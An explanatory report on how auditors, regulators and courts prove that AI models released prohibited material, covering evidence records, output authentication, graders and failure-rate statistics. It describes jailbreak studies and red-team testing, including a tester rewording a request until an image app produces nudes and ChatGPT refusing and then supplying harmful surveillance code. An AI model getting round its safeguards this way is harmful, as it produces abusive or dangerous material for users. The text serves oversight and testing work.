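# How auditors and regulators enforce limits on what AI models may release

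## What is a prohibited release, and when does it break a rule?

An AI model such as a chatbot or an image generator returns an output each time someone sends it an input, or prompt. Most outputs are lawful, but a sexual image of a child is a crime in nearly every country, and several pages copied word for word from a recent novel may infringe copyright. Developers, the companies that make the models, try to stop unlawful outputs before and after they put a model on the market. When they fail, outside testers, public authorities and courts have to work out what happened, which rule the output broke and who should be held responsible.

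A prohibited release is a model output containing material that a law, licence or binding commitment forbids the model to give out. In the AI industry, "release" more often means publishing a model, either by opening it to customers or by posting its files for download. Here it refers only to a model's outputs, so a lawfully published model can still make a prohibited release.

A finding is a documented claim that a model made a prohibited release, or would make one under stated conditions. Many findings come from developer testing, which the company making the model runs or commissions before and after launch. Others come from external auditors, people or bodies outside the developer who test a model or check the developer's claims, with or without a legal mandate. External auditors usually have black-box access, which means they can only send inputs and read outputs. White-box access lets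 testers inspect the model's internals, such as its weights (the numbers set during training) and its activations (the values it computes while producing an answer). Testers probe the model's safeguards, which are any measures meant to stop a prohibited release, such as training the model to refuse or filtering its outputs.

### The kinds of forbidden material

Regulators in 2026 have focused most on sexual images of real people. In a typical case, a user uploads a photograph of a clothed colleague and asks for a version without the clothes. If the person is a child, criminal law forbids the image outright. That law is changing in the EU, and EUbusiness' *Agreement on EU rules to combat child sexual abuse* (2026) reports a provisional deal in June on updated offences. If the person is an adult, whether the image breaks a rule depends on consent, which nobody can determine from the picture.

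Even deciding whether the image itself is prohibited takes some judgment. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* reproduces EU legislators' reasons for their new ban on tools that make such intimate images. The ban covers realistic depictions of identifiable people. It excludes cartoons, physically impossible bodies, and edits to an existing intimate photograph that reveal nothing more, such as a new background. A grader, the person or program that decides whether an output counts as prohibited, has to make distinctions like these for every image in a test.

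A chatbot can reveal personal data retained from its training, such as a private individual's home address, or something a user disclosed in an earlier conversation. According to Rijo (2026), in *Council of Europe drafts privacy rules for AI chatbots and agents*, draft guidelines from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, cover both cases, with adoption planned for November 2026.

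A model can memorise copyrighted text, which means it retains passages from its training data in a form it can reproduce. If a user types the first line of a song and the model prints the remaining verses, the rights holder may be able to forbid that release. Courts have begun to rule on the separate question of whether a memorised passage is an unlawful copy even before the model prints it.

Dangerous technical instructions are harder to match to a specific rule. The standard example is directions for making a nerve agent, but Hussain and Vincent (2026), in *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant?*, give a more everyday one. They asked ChatGPT for the technical specifications of a covert audio surveillance network in an apartment, and it described hidden microphones, encrypted links and backup power. The law may not forbid a chatbot to write this, even though most people would call it harmful.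 Some of the study's other prompts, such as one for a facial recognition system with several cameras, could be ordinary engineering work. Statutes on weapons information often depend on the intent of the person passing it on, which is hard to apply to a machine. In practice, the limit on instructions is therefore often the developer's own policy.

Content banned by a state is the category that varies most from country to country. China's 2023 measures on generative AI services forbid content that incites subversion of state power. A chatbot offered to the public in China would probably break them by giving a frank account of the 1989 killings around Tiananmen Square, though the same answer would be lawful almost everywhere else. Democracies also have such bans, but narrower ones. Germany, for example, punishes Holocaust denial.

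### Who sets the limit, and who can act on a breach

These limits come from criminal law, data protection law, copyright, AI-specific laws and developers' published promises, and they overlap a good deal. A fake nude of a real woman may be a criminal offence by the person who ordered it, an unlawful use of her personal data, which includes her face, a breach of AI law by the company that supplied the tool, and a violation of that company's terms of use. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the European Commission, the British communications regulator Ofcom, and the British and Irish data protection authorities each opened formal investigations connected with AI-generated sexualised images. EU legislators expected such overlap, and their recitals leave criminal prosecution and private lawsuits open alongside the new ban, subject to the principle that nobody faces criminal punishment twice for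 the same conduct.

Unlike the other limits, a developer's published commitments are not automatically enforceable. They can become enforceable through a contract, or through consumer law if they misled buyers. EU law now has a more direct method. Under the text set out in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a company under investigation may offer commitments, and the regulator may make them binding by decision. A company that then breaks them can be fined.

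Five sorts of actor may take up a finding, and their powers differ a great deal.

| Actor | What it can do with a finding | Can it compel the developer? |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Retrain the model, add a filter, suspend users | It controls its own product and needs no compulsion |
| External auditor | Test, report, publish, complain to an authority | No, unless a contract or a regulator's appointment gives it rights |
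| Government testing institute | Test by agreement with developers, advise ministers | Generally no |
| Regulator | Demand documents, order changes, impose penalties | Yes, within the limits of its statute |
| Court | Award damages, forbid conduct, review a regulator's decision | Yes, once someone brings a case |

A regulator here is a public authority with legal power to do what the table lists. The most important one for large models in Europe is the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act's rules on "general-purpose AI models", the Act's term for models that can do many different tasks and be built into many products. The AI Office and the national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

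Developers act fastest, often against the user rather than the model. Hussain and Vincent recount how OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, banned accounts in February 2025 that it attributed to China. The users had debugged a tool with ChatGPT for spotting human rights demonstrations on social media. The bans stopped those users but did not change the model's ability to debug such a tool for someone else.

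Auditors and testing institutes have influence but no authority of their own. The UK AI Security Institute, for instance, tests leading models by arrangement with the companies and cannot order them to change any model. But the AI Office may appoint independent outside experts and auditors to help it monitor compliance. An auditor appointed this way can bring the same test results to an investigation in which the Office can demand answers.

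### Output rules and safeguard rules

Two laws may forbid the same image and still require very different evidence of a violation. A forbidden output is enough by itself to break an output rule, whereas a developer breaks a safeguard rule by failing to take adequate measures against such outputs.

Copyright works largely as an output rule. A songwriter who sues over lyrics in a model's output must show that the song is protected, that the output reproduces a substantial part of it, that the output came from the model, and that the defendant is legally responsible for it. In most countries, showing that the defendant took care does not defeat the basic claim, although it may affect the damages. One authenticated output may therefore be enough. The dispute will tend to be about whether the developer or the user who asked for the lyrics is responsible for making the copy, and whether an exception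 such as fair use applies.

In 2026, Minnesota passed a nudification law that is close to an output rule, though it also covers downloads that produce no image. The text adopted by the Minnesota Legislature sets a civil penalty of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use. According to the Minnesota House Research Department (2026), the law exempts tools whose results depend on the user's own technical skill and lets the person depicted claim up to three times the actual damages.

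The law's future is uncertain. xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok, sued on 27 July, arguing that it restricts speech too broadly. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* records that the trial court refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited almost three months to sue. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that a federal appeals court then blocked it temporarily.

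For most products, the EU's ban, in force since 2 December 2026, works as a requirement to have safeguards. Supplying a system intended to make the forbidden images is enough to break the ban. For any other system, an authority must prove that the forbidden image is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome", obtainable without significant technical modification, and that the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent that outcome reliably and to correct observed or reported misuse.

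Under a rule like this, an authentic output only suggests that the measures were inadequate. The developer may concede that its model produced the image and still win. According to the recitals, measures are adequate if they match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent such images or sufficiently reduce their likelihood. Their examples include cleaning the training data, training the model to refuse, filtering outputs and detecting abusive users. The developer holds most of the evidence about these measures, so legal powers to demand documents and access matter much more under a safeguard rule.

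Because developers have a duty to correct reported misuse, sending a developer a finding changes its legal position. The company then knows about the problem, and a safeguard that was defensible before the report may be hard to defend a month later if the same prompt still works.

A company can break a safeguard rule even if its model never produces a forbidden output. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms to identify, analyse and mitigate the risks of their services. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that the social network X fell short of this duty because none of its three annual risk reports assessed Grok. If that is right, X fell short regardless of what Grok produced.

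Legislators have a reason to accept the extra difficulty of proof. Nobody knows how to build a capable image model that can never be tricked, so a strict output rule would eventually make even careful developers liable. The EU recitals present the limit to "reasonable and adequate" measures as part of what makes the ban a proportionate restriction on free expression and on business. The drawback is that a company may wrong the person in the picture without breaking a safeguard rule. That person would need an output rule, such as a privacy or image right under national law, to get any remedy.

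Data protection law contains both types. In the EU, a company needs a lawful basis for disclosing personal data and must take appropriate measures to secure it. A single leaked address can raise both issues, and an investigator who does not decide early which to pursue may collect the wrong evidence.

### Can, does and did

People often confuse three claims when they discuss findings. The first is that a model can release something under stated conditions. The second is that it does so in ordinary use, which is a claim about how often real users get such outputs. The third is that it did so for a particular person on a particular date.

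Between March and May 2026, Hussain and Vincent put 110 surveillance requests to ChatGPT through its public website and read every answer. Half were plain requests, and half used jailbreaks, wordings designed to get around a model's safeguards. ChatGPT gave substantive guidance for 40 of the 55 jailbreak prompts and 33 of the 55 plain ones. Hussain and Vincent say the 60 percent rate for plain requests applies only to the prompts they tested. They had developed those prompts by trial against ChatGPT itself, and the range of possible requests is unlimited, so no fixed set can show how often the model complies in general.

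The study does show that the public version of ChatGPT that spring could give such guidance to someone who simply asked. This is a fairly strong sense of "can", because it took no special access and, for the plain requests, no trickery. If a model gives such guidance only after retraining or hundreds of contrived attempts, it "can" do so in a much weaker sense, which might not count at all under the EU ban.

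Showing what a model does in ordinary use requires examining a representative sample of real conversations, which usually only the developer has. Outside tests are a poor substitute because they can understate or overstate how often a model fails. For example, if a model fails once in every hundred thousand requests, a tester who tries fifty prompts will almost certainly see no failures, but ten million requests will produce about a hundred.

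Evidence that a model produced a particular output can be unreliable. The screenshot may have been altered, a different version of the model may have been running, or the user may have pasted the text in first. Proof that the model produced the output shows that it could do so at the time, but is weak evidence of how often it does so. It also can't establish what the current version would do, because the developer may have changed the model since.

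Showing that a model broke an output rule generally requires proof of what the model did. The EU ban depends first on what a system can do repeatably and foreseeably, and then on its safeguards. Claims about ordinary use matter most under laws concerned with the scale of a risk, such as the Digital Services Act. These claims are also the hardest for outsiders to prove.

### One finding, from prompt to penalty

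Halden, an invented company, offers people in the EU an image app built on its own general-purpose model. A tester at a charity uploads a photograph of a colleague who has agreed to take part, and asks the app to undress him. The app refuses. She rewords the request and gets a realistic nude. She repeats the reworded prompt twenty times over three days, and it works fourteen times.

Because the colleague consented, none of these images is a prohibited release. The tester concludes that the app would make one if a user did the same with a stranger's photograph. To support this, she has to show that the app never checked for consent, and record the exact prompts, dates, settings and all twenty results, including the six refusals. Halden may reply that twenty attempts with one photograph prove little. It may also complain that she broke its terms of use, a threat that some testers will take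 seriously.

She reports the finding to Halden, which thanks her but changes nothing. When the prompt still works five weeks later, she complains to the AI Office. The AI Office is the right body because Halden made both the app and the model underneath. If Halden had built the app on another company's model, the complaint would normally go to a national authority. The European Commission's *EU ban on AI 'nudification' apps starts to apply* describes an online tool for complaints within the AI Office's remit and says individuals and organisations can also go directly to court.

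The AI Office now sends Halden a request for information, a regulator's formal demand for documents or answers. In the milder version, Halden doesn't have to reply but can be fined for a misleading reply. If the AI Office issues the request as a formal decision, Halden must answer. The AI Office can also order access to the system and explanations of how it works. It wants to know what the tester could not see: which filters Halden ran, what its tests had shown before launch, how many users had found the same wording, and what the company did with her report.

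Suppose the documents show that Halden's staff had found the weakness before launch and postponed the repair. The AI Office sends its preliminary findings, and Halden may respond or offer commitments. If the AI Office rejects the offer, it can order a repair and impose a fine of up to €35 million or, for an undertaking, up to 7 percent of worldwide annual turnover. Halden can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which may cancel, lower or raise it.

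The repair still needs checking. Halden could block only the tester's exact wording and miss a dozen variants, or block all bare skin, so that a doctor can no longer use the app for the anatomical images the ban permits.

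## What must a finding contain before an authority can rely on it?

An official who receives a finding did not see the model produce the output, and the developer has a reason to dispute the finding. The record has to include enough detail for the official to check what the tester did and, if the model still behaves the same way, reproduce the output.

There is no standard form for recording a finding. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) compared 12 systems for reporting flaws in AI products, whose forms ranged from seven to 53 fields. Most asked only for the model's name or left further details to a free-text box. Developers told the researchers that they also need the version, the access channel and the user's location, because one name such as Claude covers several versions, a website, a programming interface (API) and other companies' products. A regulator also needs to know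 which rule the output broke and who decided that it did.

The table shows the record that the charity in the Halden example might send to the AI Office. The details are invented, and the wording of the requests stays in a sealed annex so that readers can't reuse it.

| Item | The charity's entry | Why the authority needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact input | Photograph P1 and two written requests, word for word, in sealed annex A | A small change of wording can change the result |
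| Earlier conversation | None; a new session for every attempt | Earlier messages can steer an answer or supply its content |
| Account and settings | Free adult account opened in Belgium on 11 January 2027; web app; default settings | Filters may differ by age, country, product and subscription |
| Version | App version 3.2 on screen; no model version on screen | It ties the result to one system and shows what to ask Halden |
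| Date and time | 12 to 14 January 2027, with a time for each attempt | Halden's logs can then confirm or refute each attempt |
| Full output | 15 images and 7 refusals, as original files in sealed annex B | An excerpt can hide a warning or a refusal |
| Number of attempts | First wording: 1 refusal. Second wording: 1 image, then 20 repeats giving 14 images and 6 refusals | It shows how repeatable the result is |
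| Consent | Signed consent from the man in P1; screen recording of an upload page that asks nothing about consent | The ban concerns images made without consent |
| Rule | The EU ban on AI nudification: a realistic intimate image of an identifiable person is a foreseeable and reproducible outcome | It determines which facts matter |
| Graders | Two staff members working separately from written criteria; they agreed on 20 of 22 results, and a third settled the rest | The authority can judge the grading for itself |
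| Custody | Encrypted originals with the charity's lawyer since 14 January; a log of every copy | It shows who could have altered the files |
| Notice to Halden | Report sent on 15 January; the second wording worked again on 19 February | Halden knew of the problem from the first date |

The charity lists its first successful image separately from the twenty repeats. The tester repeated the wording because it had produced that image, so counting the image as one of the trials would inflate the success rate.

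The charity matches its evidence to the parts of the ban, because a complaint that only alleges a breach of the AI Act gives the authority little to work with. If it were relying on Halden's own published policy, it should also save a dated copy. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine model developers and found none that ties its content policy to a particular model version, so a tester who saves only the output may be unable to show later what the company had promised at the time.

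### Why the same test can give a different result

A language model calculates a probability for each possible next word and then usually draws one at random. A setting called temperature controls how often the model picks less likely words. The same request can therefore produce a refusal and, a minute later, a full answer.

*The Instability of Safety* (Larsen, 2025) tested four small open models on 876 harmful requests, with each model answering every request under 20 combinations of temperature and random starting point. Depending on the model, between 18 and 28 percent of the requests received differing verdicts across those runs. Requests for copyrighted text were by far the least stable. Even at temperature zero, where the model always takes the most likely word, 5 to 12 percent of verdicts varied, partly because of small computing differences and partly because the grader was inconsistent.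 Larger commercial models may be steadier. Still, a developer needs more than one refusal to rebut a finding, and a tester needs more than one image to show that an outcome is reproducible. The next section covers the statistical question of how many runs are enough.

Repeated runs only help if the model stays the same. In September 2025, Facchini tested four models for bias by having them act as startup investors and varying only the founder's gender, origin and university (*Auditing a Moving Target*, 2026). A year later, Facchini could no longer retest three of the four in the same way, because their providers had retired two and withdrawn the third from the access route used in the audit. Any auditor could face the same problem, including one testing for prohibited releases.

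The fourth model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, was still available under the same dated name, but its overall pattern of bias had changed significantly. Its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth, although no single change passed the strictest statistical test. Another run five weeks later showed no further detectable change. The prompts were identical, so the test itself had not caused the difference. Facchini could not determine whether OpenAI had changed how it ran the model or replaced it.

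In the first round of that audit, Facchini also did not save the version name that a provider returns with each answer. Billing records helped to fill the gap for three models, but OpenAI's usage history no longer went back far enough. Facchini logged the name for every call from the second round on, and now recommends that providers attach a version record to every response.

Changes of this kind seem to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks on 189 commercially hosted models over more than four months. The researchers requested the probabilities for a single word and detected 37 suspected changes across seven of ten providers. Two of the companies they contacted declined to give details, and one of these said it makes changes regularly. The method is very cheap, so if a company makes those probabilities available, an auditor could run it alongside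 a longer test to learn whether the model changed partway through.

Outsiders can rarely confirm which version of a model they are testing. None of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's sample lets an outsider verify that the model answering a request is the one described in its safety report. Seven of the nine also run a chatbot, and none of those seven discloses which dated version the chatbot uses. Hussain and Vincent could therefore give only the dates of their ChatGPT tests, not the model version. Better identification is possible. The hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from that version's contents, so a tester who records the code can check later whether the same version is running.

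### Proving that the output is genuine

Screenshots are easy to forge, and a user can edit an exported conversation without leaving a trace. Even a sharing link on the company's own website may later display something different. Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) list these weaknesses in *VCT* and add that chatbots let users rewrite earlier messages and regenerate answers, so it may be unclear which version of a conversation is the "true" one. The developer controls the only complete logs and may delete them on its normal schedule. A tester who expects a dispute should therefore ask the developer early to preserve them, giving the account, session and time of each attempt. A charity can only request chat logs, while a court can order a company to keep them or hand them over.

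Testers can make later tampering detectable by recording a hash of each file. A hash, or file fingerprint, is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing one pixel or letter produces a different code. If the charity hashes its 15 images on the day of the test, anyone can later check the files against those hashes. Because the charity could alter an image and compute a new hash, *AuditWeave* (2026), which presents a system for tamper-evident records, recommends submitting the hash to an independent timestamping service. The timestamp proves that the file existed in that form by that date.

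Checking that a file hasn't been altered doesn't prove that it came from Halden's app. *Correct Answers, Unsupported Findings* (2026), a study of records from AI agents, makes the same distinction. For agents, which are models that can use tools such as web search, the study recommends keeping each tool call and its result in the original order. Any summary that a model wrote should be labeled as such, or a reader may take it for part of the original log.

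Developers could help establish where a conversation came from. Xing and colleagues propose that the user and the company both sign a linked chain of hashes covering the conversation, so that neither could later change it alone. In their prototype, this added about 0.9 percent to the storage needed for a typical conversation. But companies would have to build the feature, and they may see little benefit in certifying evidence against themselves.

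Independent replication is currently the most persuasive way to show that a finding is authentic. If an official with a new account gets the same result from the same input, it hardly matters whether a charity's screenshots are authentic. The developer can repair the model as soon as it hears of the finding, so ideally a second tester repeats the work before anyone notifies the company. After a repair, a failed replication reveals little about how the model behaved before, and the authority must judge the original record on its own.

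A record that has to stand by itself needs a documented chain of custody. *Forensic Implications of Localized AI* (2026) describes this as recording every step from the first capture of the evidence to the final analysis. For the charity, this means a simple list of who held the files, when they passed them on, and what they did with them. A grader who crops an image should work on a copy and note the change.

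American courts set a fairly low bar for admitting such material. The party offering an item must produce enough evidence to support a finding that it is what the party claims. According to *A Deepfake Evidentiary Rule (Just in Case)*, the likely route for computer-generated evidence is Rule 901(b)(9) of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which covers evidence showing that a process produces accurate results. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules' May *Meeting Agenda* (2026) included a draft rule on deepfakes that the committee had prepared but not approved. Under the draft, a party that calls an item fake would first have to produce evidence that it is. That would suit findings about AI models quite well, since a developer that disputes a screenshot usually has the logs to check it. European authorities generally weigh evidence more freely, so gaps in a record tend to reduce its weight rather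 than make it inadmissible.

### Who decides that the output is prohibited?

Once an output is known to be authentic, a grader must still compare it with the rule. People do this slowly, so testers with thousands of outputs use AI graders. In the United States, a proposed Rule 707 would have applied the reliability test for expert evidence to machine-generated evidence. Under that test, judges consider, among other things, whether a method has a known error rate. Proskauer's *Machine-Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the responsible committee sent the proposal back for further study in June 2026. Whatever happens to the rule, a developer's lawyer can ask whether an AI grader has a known error rate, and the answers so far are not reassuring.

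Larsen had two AI graders assess the same answers from two of the models. The graders agreed 89.1 percent of the time, but most answers were obvious refusals. Corrected for chance, their agreement was 0.62 on a scale where 1 is perfect. For one model, changing the grader lowered the share of requests with differing verdicts from 32 to 27 percent.

Automated graders may not apply the rule at all. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) audited "guard models", which are classifiers trained to flag unacceptable text, and probes that read a model's internal activations. The audit began with cases from 20 regulatory areas, each pairing a written rule with a scenario. A detector that guesses scores 0.5, and one that ranks every violation above every compliant case scores 1. Deleting the rule raised the average score of the researchers' own probe by 0.003, and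 the score did not fall significantly in any area. Deleting the scenario but keeping the rule lowered the score from 0.95 to 0.56. The probe was recognising scenarios that sounded like violations, a failure the paper calls rule blindness.

The next test required a detector to use both the rule and the scenario. In one example, a dormant bank account holds $2,500. The first rule allows simplified checks on personal accounts below $1,000 and institutional accounts below $5,000, so using them breaks the rule if the account is personal but not if it is institutional. The second rule swaps the limits, which reverses both verdicts. The test had 200 such sets of two rules and two scenarios, for a total of 800 cases.

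The ready-made guards and probes scored between 0.50 and 0.54, close to guessing, and a probe retrained on the test itself reached only 0.67. One of the guards, designed to read any policy the user supplies, scored 0.535. In a related experiment, the researchers took 182 violations that this guard had flagged and replaced the broken rule with one that permitted the conduct. The guard changed its verdict in only 7.1 percent of cases, even though it usually cited the correct clause. An AI grader's citation of a legal provision is therefore poor evidence that the provision affected its verdict.

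An ordinary language model scored 0.507 when it had to answer in a single word and 0.849 when it could reason step by step first. With reasoning, it got all four verdicts right in 74 percent of the sets, against about 6 percent by guessing. This was a single run on 40 of the 200 sets, and the guards and probes in these tests used fairly small models, so the audit doesn't show how well the strongest current models would do. It does suggest that anyone who submits AI-graded evidence could check the grader by giving it some of the same outputs with the rule reversed and reporting how many verdicts change.

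Counting refusals is also an unreliable way to test a safeguard. In their ChatGPT study, Hussain and Vincent found four answers that declined the request and then supplied code for a narrower but still harmful version, such as a program for logging text messages. Two established classifiers, HarmBench and StrongREJECT, scored all four as not harmful. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help suppress protesters, then explained how surveillance systems could identify the organisers. A program that searches for phrases such as "I can't help" would count that answer as a success for the safeguard.

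Four misgraded answers make little difference to a total of 110, but if one of them is the subject of a complaint, the grader's error decides the case. Clear instructions reduce this risk. GPT-5, used as a grader, agreed with the human verdict on 84.5 percent of answers when its instructions didn't say whether help following a refusal counts as help, and on 92.7 percent when they said it does. The human verdicts all came from one person, so these figures measure agreement with that person's judgment, which may be wrong in places.

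Two people working separately are probably still the best graders for a finding about a few dozen outputs. They should record facts before conclusions. Under the EU ban, for instance, they would note whether the person is identifiable, whether the image is realistic and what it exposes. If the authority reads the law differently from the charity, it can reuse these observations without grading the outputs again.

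### Evidence that nobody may circulate

Some outputs are illegal to keep. Longpre and colleagues warn that holding or submitting sexual images of children, real or synthetic, may be an offence even when done to provide evidence, and they found that few reporting systems give guidance on this. The reporting tool they built begins with a question about such material. If the person answers yes, the tool directs them to the appropriate authorities and does not accept the report.

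A tester who comes across such an image should not save a copy or send it to a colleague for a second opinion. The tester can usually keep a record of the time, the account and the session, with a short description in words. The police or an authorised hotline can use these details to seek the output from the developer, whose logs become the main evidence. The authorised body can then compute a hash, which lets others refer to the image, or recognise an exact copy, without seeing it. A hash can't show what the image depicts, so someone with legal authority must have looked at the original and recorded a judgment.

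Instructions for a weapon are often lawful to possess, but publishing them as proof that a model gave them out would spread the danger. The usual solution is to split the record in two. The open part describes the output in general terms, such as "a detailed answer on producing a toxic agent", and gives a hash of the full text. The full text is encrypted so that only the authority and cleared experts can open it. The hash connects the two parts, so nobody can later replace the model's answer with a more alarming one.

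An authority needs experts here for their knowledge as well as their discretion. A layperson can't tell whether confidently written instructions would work, and an answer full of errors may not fall under the rule. The open part of the finding should therefore give the experts' qualifications, the question they answered and any disagreement between them.

Someone can recover a short secret from its fingerprint by guessing. If a chatbot has disclosed a private phone number, for example, anyone can hash every possible number and look for the match. The tester can prevent this by adding a long random string to the number before hashing it and keeping the string in the sealed copy.

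The developer must also have a fair chance to respond, even when some of the evidence is confidential. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets rules for this in AI Act cases against providers of general-purpose models. Outside experts who test a model for the Commission must keep sensitive information confidential and maintain security protocols. After the Commission sends its preliminary findings, the provider can ask for redacted copies of the documents mentioned in them. Only named outside lawyers, economists and technical experts may see the unredacted file, if necessary on the Commission's premises, and they may not share its contents with the provider.

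These rules appear to be written mainly to protect business secrets, but they also cover "other confidential information", which could include a dangerous output. In exceptional cases the Commission may withhold a document even from the outside experts, if disclosure would harm whoever supplied it more than it would help the defence. The company would then have to answer a finding without anyone on its side having examined the main evidence.

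## How many tests show that a restriction fails, or that it holds?

One authentic output proves that a model can make a prohibited release, but no number of refusals proves that it can't, because the next request might succeed. If the charity shows its 15 images and Halden replies with a log of 3,000 refused requests, both records may be accurate. The charity has shown that a failure is possible, and Halden has shown that failures are probably uncommon among requests like the ones it tested. Simple arithmetic gives a limit on how common they could be.

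### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a model fails on a fraction p of requests, and a tester sends n requests chosen independently and at random. The chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^n. If the tester sees none, the usual convention is to rule out any p that would have made that result less than 5 percent likely. Setting (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 gives the largest remaining p, about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

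After 3,000 tests without a prohibited release, this upper bound is 0.1 percent. At that rate, 10 million similar requests from users would lead to about 10,000 prohibited releases. The real number may be zero, since the bound is only the highest rate that is still plausible after the tests.

Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applies this arithmetic to eight published test sets. A model that refuses all 520 requests in AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful prompts, could still fail on 0.57 percent of similar requests. The largest set has 2,100 questions, which lowers the bound to 0.14 percent. Kaur also calculates how often an unsafe model would pass by luck:

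| True failure rate | Chance of no failures in 520 tests | In 2,100 tests | In 10,000 tests | Clean tests needed to cut the chance to 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | Under 0.1% | Under 0.1% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 12.2% | Under 0.1% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 81.1% | 36.8% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 97.9% | 90.5% | 299,572 |

Existing test sets are therefore quite good at ruling out common failures but nearly useless for ruling out very rare ones. A failure rate of 1 in 100,000 might be tolerable for a restriction on song lyrics but unacceptable for one on nerve agents. China sets fixed pass marks for chatbots, but the EU ban on nudification doesn't specify an acceptable failure rate, so an authority applying it has to decide how much evidence is enough.

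Kaur suggests deriving the number of tests from how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a regulator thinks that clearing an unsafe model is a hundred times worse than delaying a safe one, and before testing considers the model equally likely to be safe or unsafe. To justify clearing the model, a clean record must be a hundred times more likely from a safe model than from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means failing on 1 percent of requests and "safe" means half that, the regulator needs 915 tests without a failure. If the unsafe rate is 0.01 percent and the safe rate is still half that, the number rises to 92,097. At some point testers can't run enough tests, and the regulator has to rely on other evidence, such as how the safeguards work.

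The same reasoning can make a failure count in the developer's favour. If the dispute is whether a model fails on 1 percent or 0.5 percent of requests, a single failure in 520 random tests is about seven times more likely at the lower rate, because a model with the higher rate would typically fail about five times. That result could help a company defend the adequacy of its safeguards, but not if the company is accused of breaking an output rule with that one output.

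Outsiders can run these tests with black-box access if they can pay for enough queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) found in an experiment on small classifiers that the number of queries mattered more than deeper access for estimating a gap between two groups.

### Repeating one request

If a restriction fails 2 percent of the time on a given prompt, a single test of that prompt will usually miss the failure. If someone sends the prompt 100 times, for example by repeatedly pressing "regenerate", the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.98^100, or about 87 percent.

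*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on five fairly small open models, using 313 harmful requests without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B answered each request once at temperature zero, it gave harmful answers to 1.6 percent of them. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent.

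An AI grader decided which of these answers were harmful. Over so many draws, a grader that wrongly flags just one harmless answer in 10,000 would give about 63 percent of requests at least one false failure. But if the grader errs about equally often on each model, the low figure for Olmo means that false alarms account for at most 18 percent of requests, so most of the increase for Llama is probably real.

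A cruder grader can distort the success rate much more. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026) reports that repeating unchanged requests had a 100 percent success rate when the grader only looked for refusal phrases. The rate fell to 50 percent when a language model graded the answers, and to 42 percent when people read them informally. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts also reversed the ranking of two attacks. A success rate therefore means little unless the tester also reports how many attempts each prompt received and what counted as success.

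The charity's second wording worked in 14 of 20 repeats, which gives a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly 46 to 88 percent for its success rate. Halden can fairly object that one photograph shows little about others, but it can't plausibly call the result a fluke. An image that appeared once in 10,000 attempts would be a much weaker case, although a user with an automated script might still obtain it.

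Brute-force testing takes many samples when failures are very rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the number needed by altering the activations of a copy of the model so that it misbehaves more often. They sample answers from the copy, then weight each harmful one by how likely the original model was to produce it, relative to the copy. If the original was a thousandth as likely to give an answer, that answer counts as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of around 1 in 10,000. The method requires white-box access, so developers are best placed to use it.

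Developers can also forecast failures that their tests are too small to reveal. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated how likely each test request was to draw out dangerous chemical or biological information. They fitted a trend to the ten riskiest requests and extended it to a larger number of requests. Forecasts for 90,000 requests based on 900 came within a factor of ten of the true risk in 86 percent of the misuse cases. Such forecasts are too rough for calculating a fine, but a developer that can make one before launch may find it harder to argue later that a failure was unforeseeable.

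### Why near-duplicate prompts count for less

The rule of three assumes that the tests are independent. Testers often break this assumption by writing a few templates and generating many variants of each. If a model refuses "write a keylogger for Windows", it will probably refuse "write a keylogger for Mac" for the same reason, so the second refusal adds little evidence that the restriction holds.

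A standard correction divides the number of prompts by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of variants per template and ρ measures how similarly the model treats them, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. For 3,000 prompts made from 120 templates with 25 variants each, even a modest ρ of 0.1 gives a divisor of 3.4, so the prompts carry about as much information as 880 independent ones. The upper bound on the failure rate after a run with no failures then rises from 0.1 to about 0.34 percent. If the model treats all variants of a template identically, the tester effectively has 120 prompts and a bound of 2.5 percent.

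Kaur recommends this formula only as an approximation and prefers a statistical model of the clusters for the final figure. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) gives a similar adjustment for error bars. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) argues that the usual formulas can fail with fewer than a few hundred data points. With zero failures, the textbook standard error is also zero, so a tester who applied it to 20 clean tests would report a perfect safeguard with no uncertainty.

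A report should also state what it counts. Kaur's example is the model card for Claude 2, an early Anthropic model. Anthropic drew five answers to each of 328 prompts and reported that four prompts had produced an answer worse than a standard refusal. The share of prompts that can cause a failure is therefore probably between 0.33 and 3.09 percent. But users receive individual answers, and the card doesn't give the number of bad ones among the 1,640.

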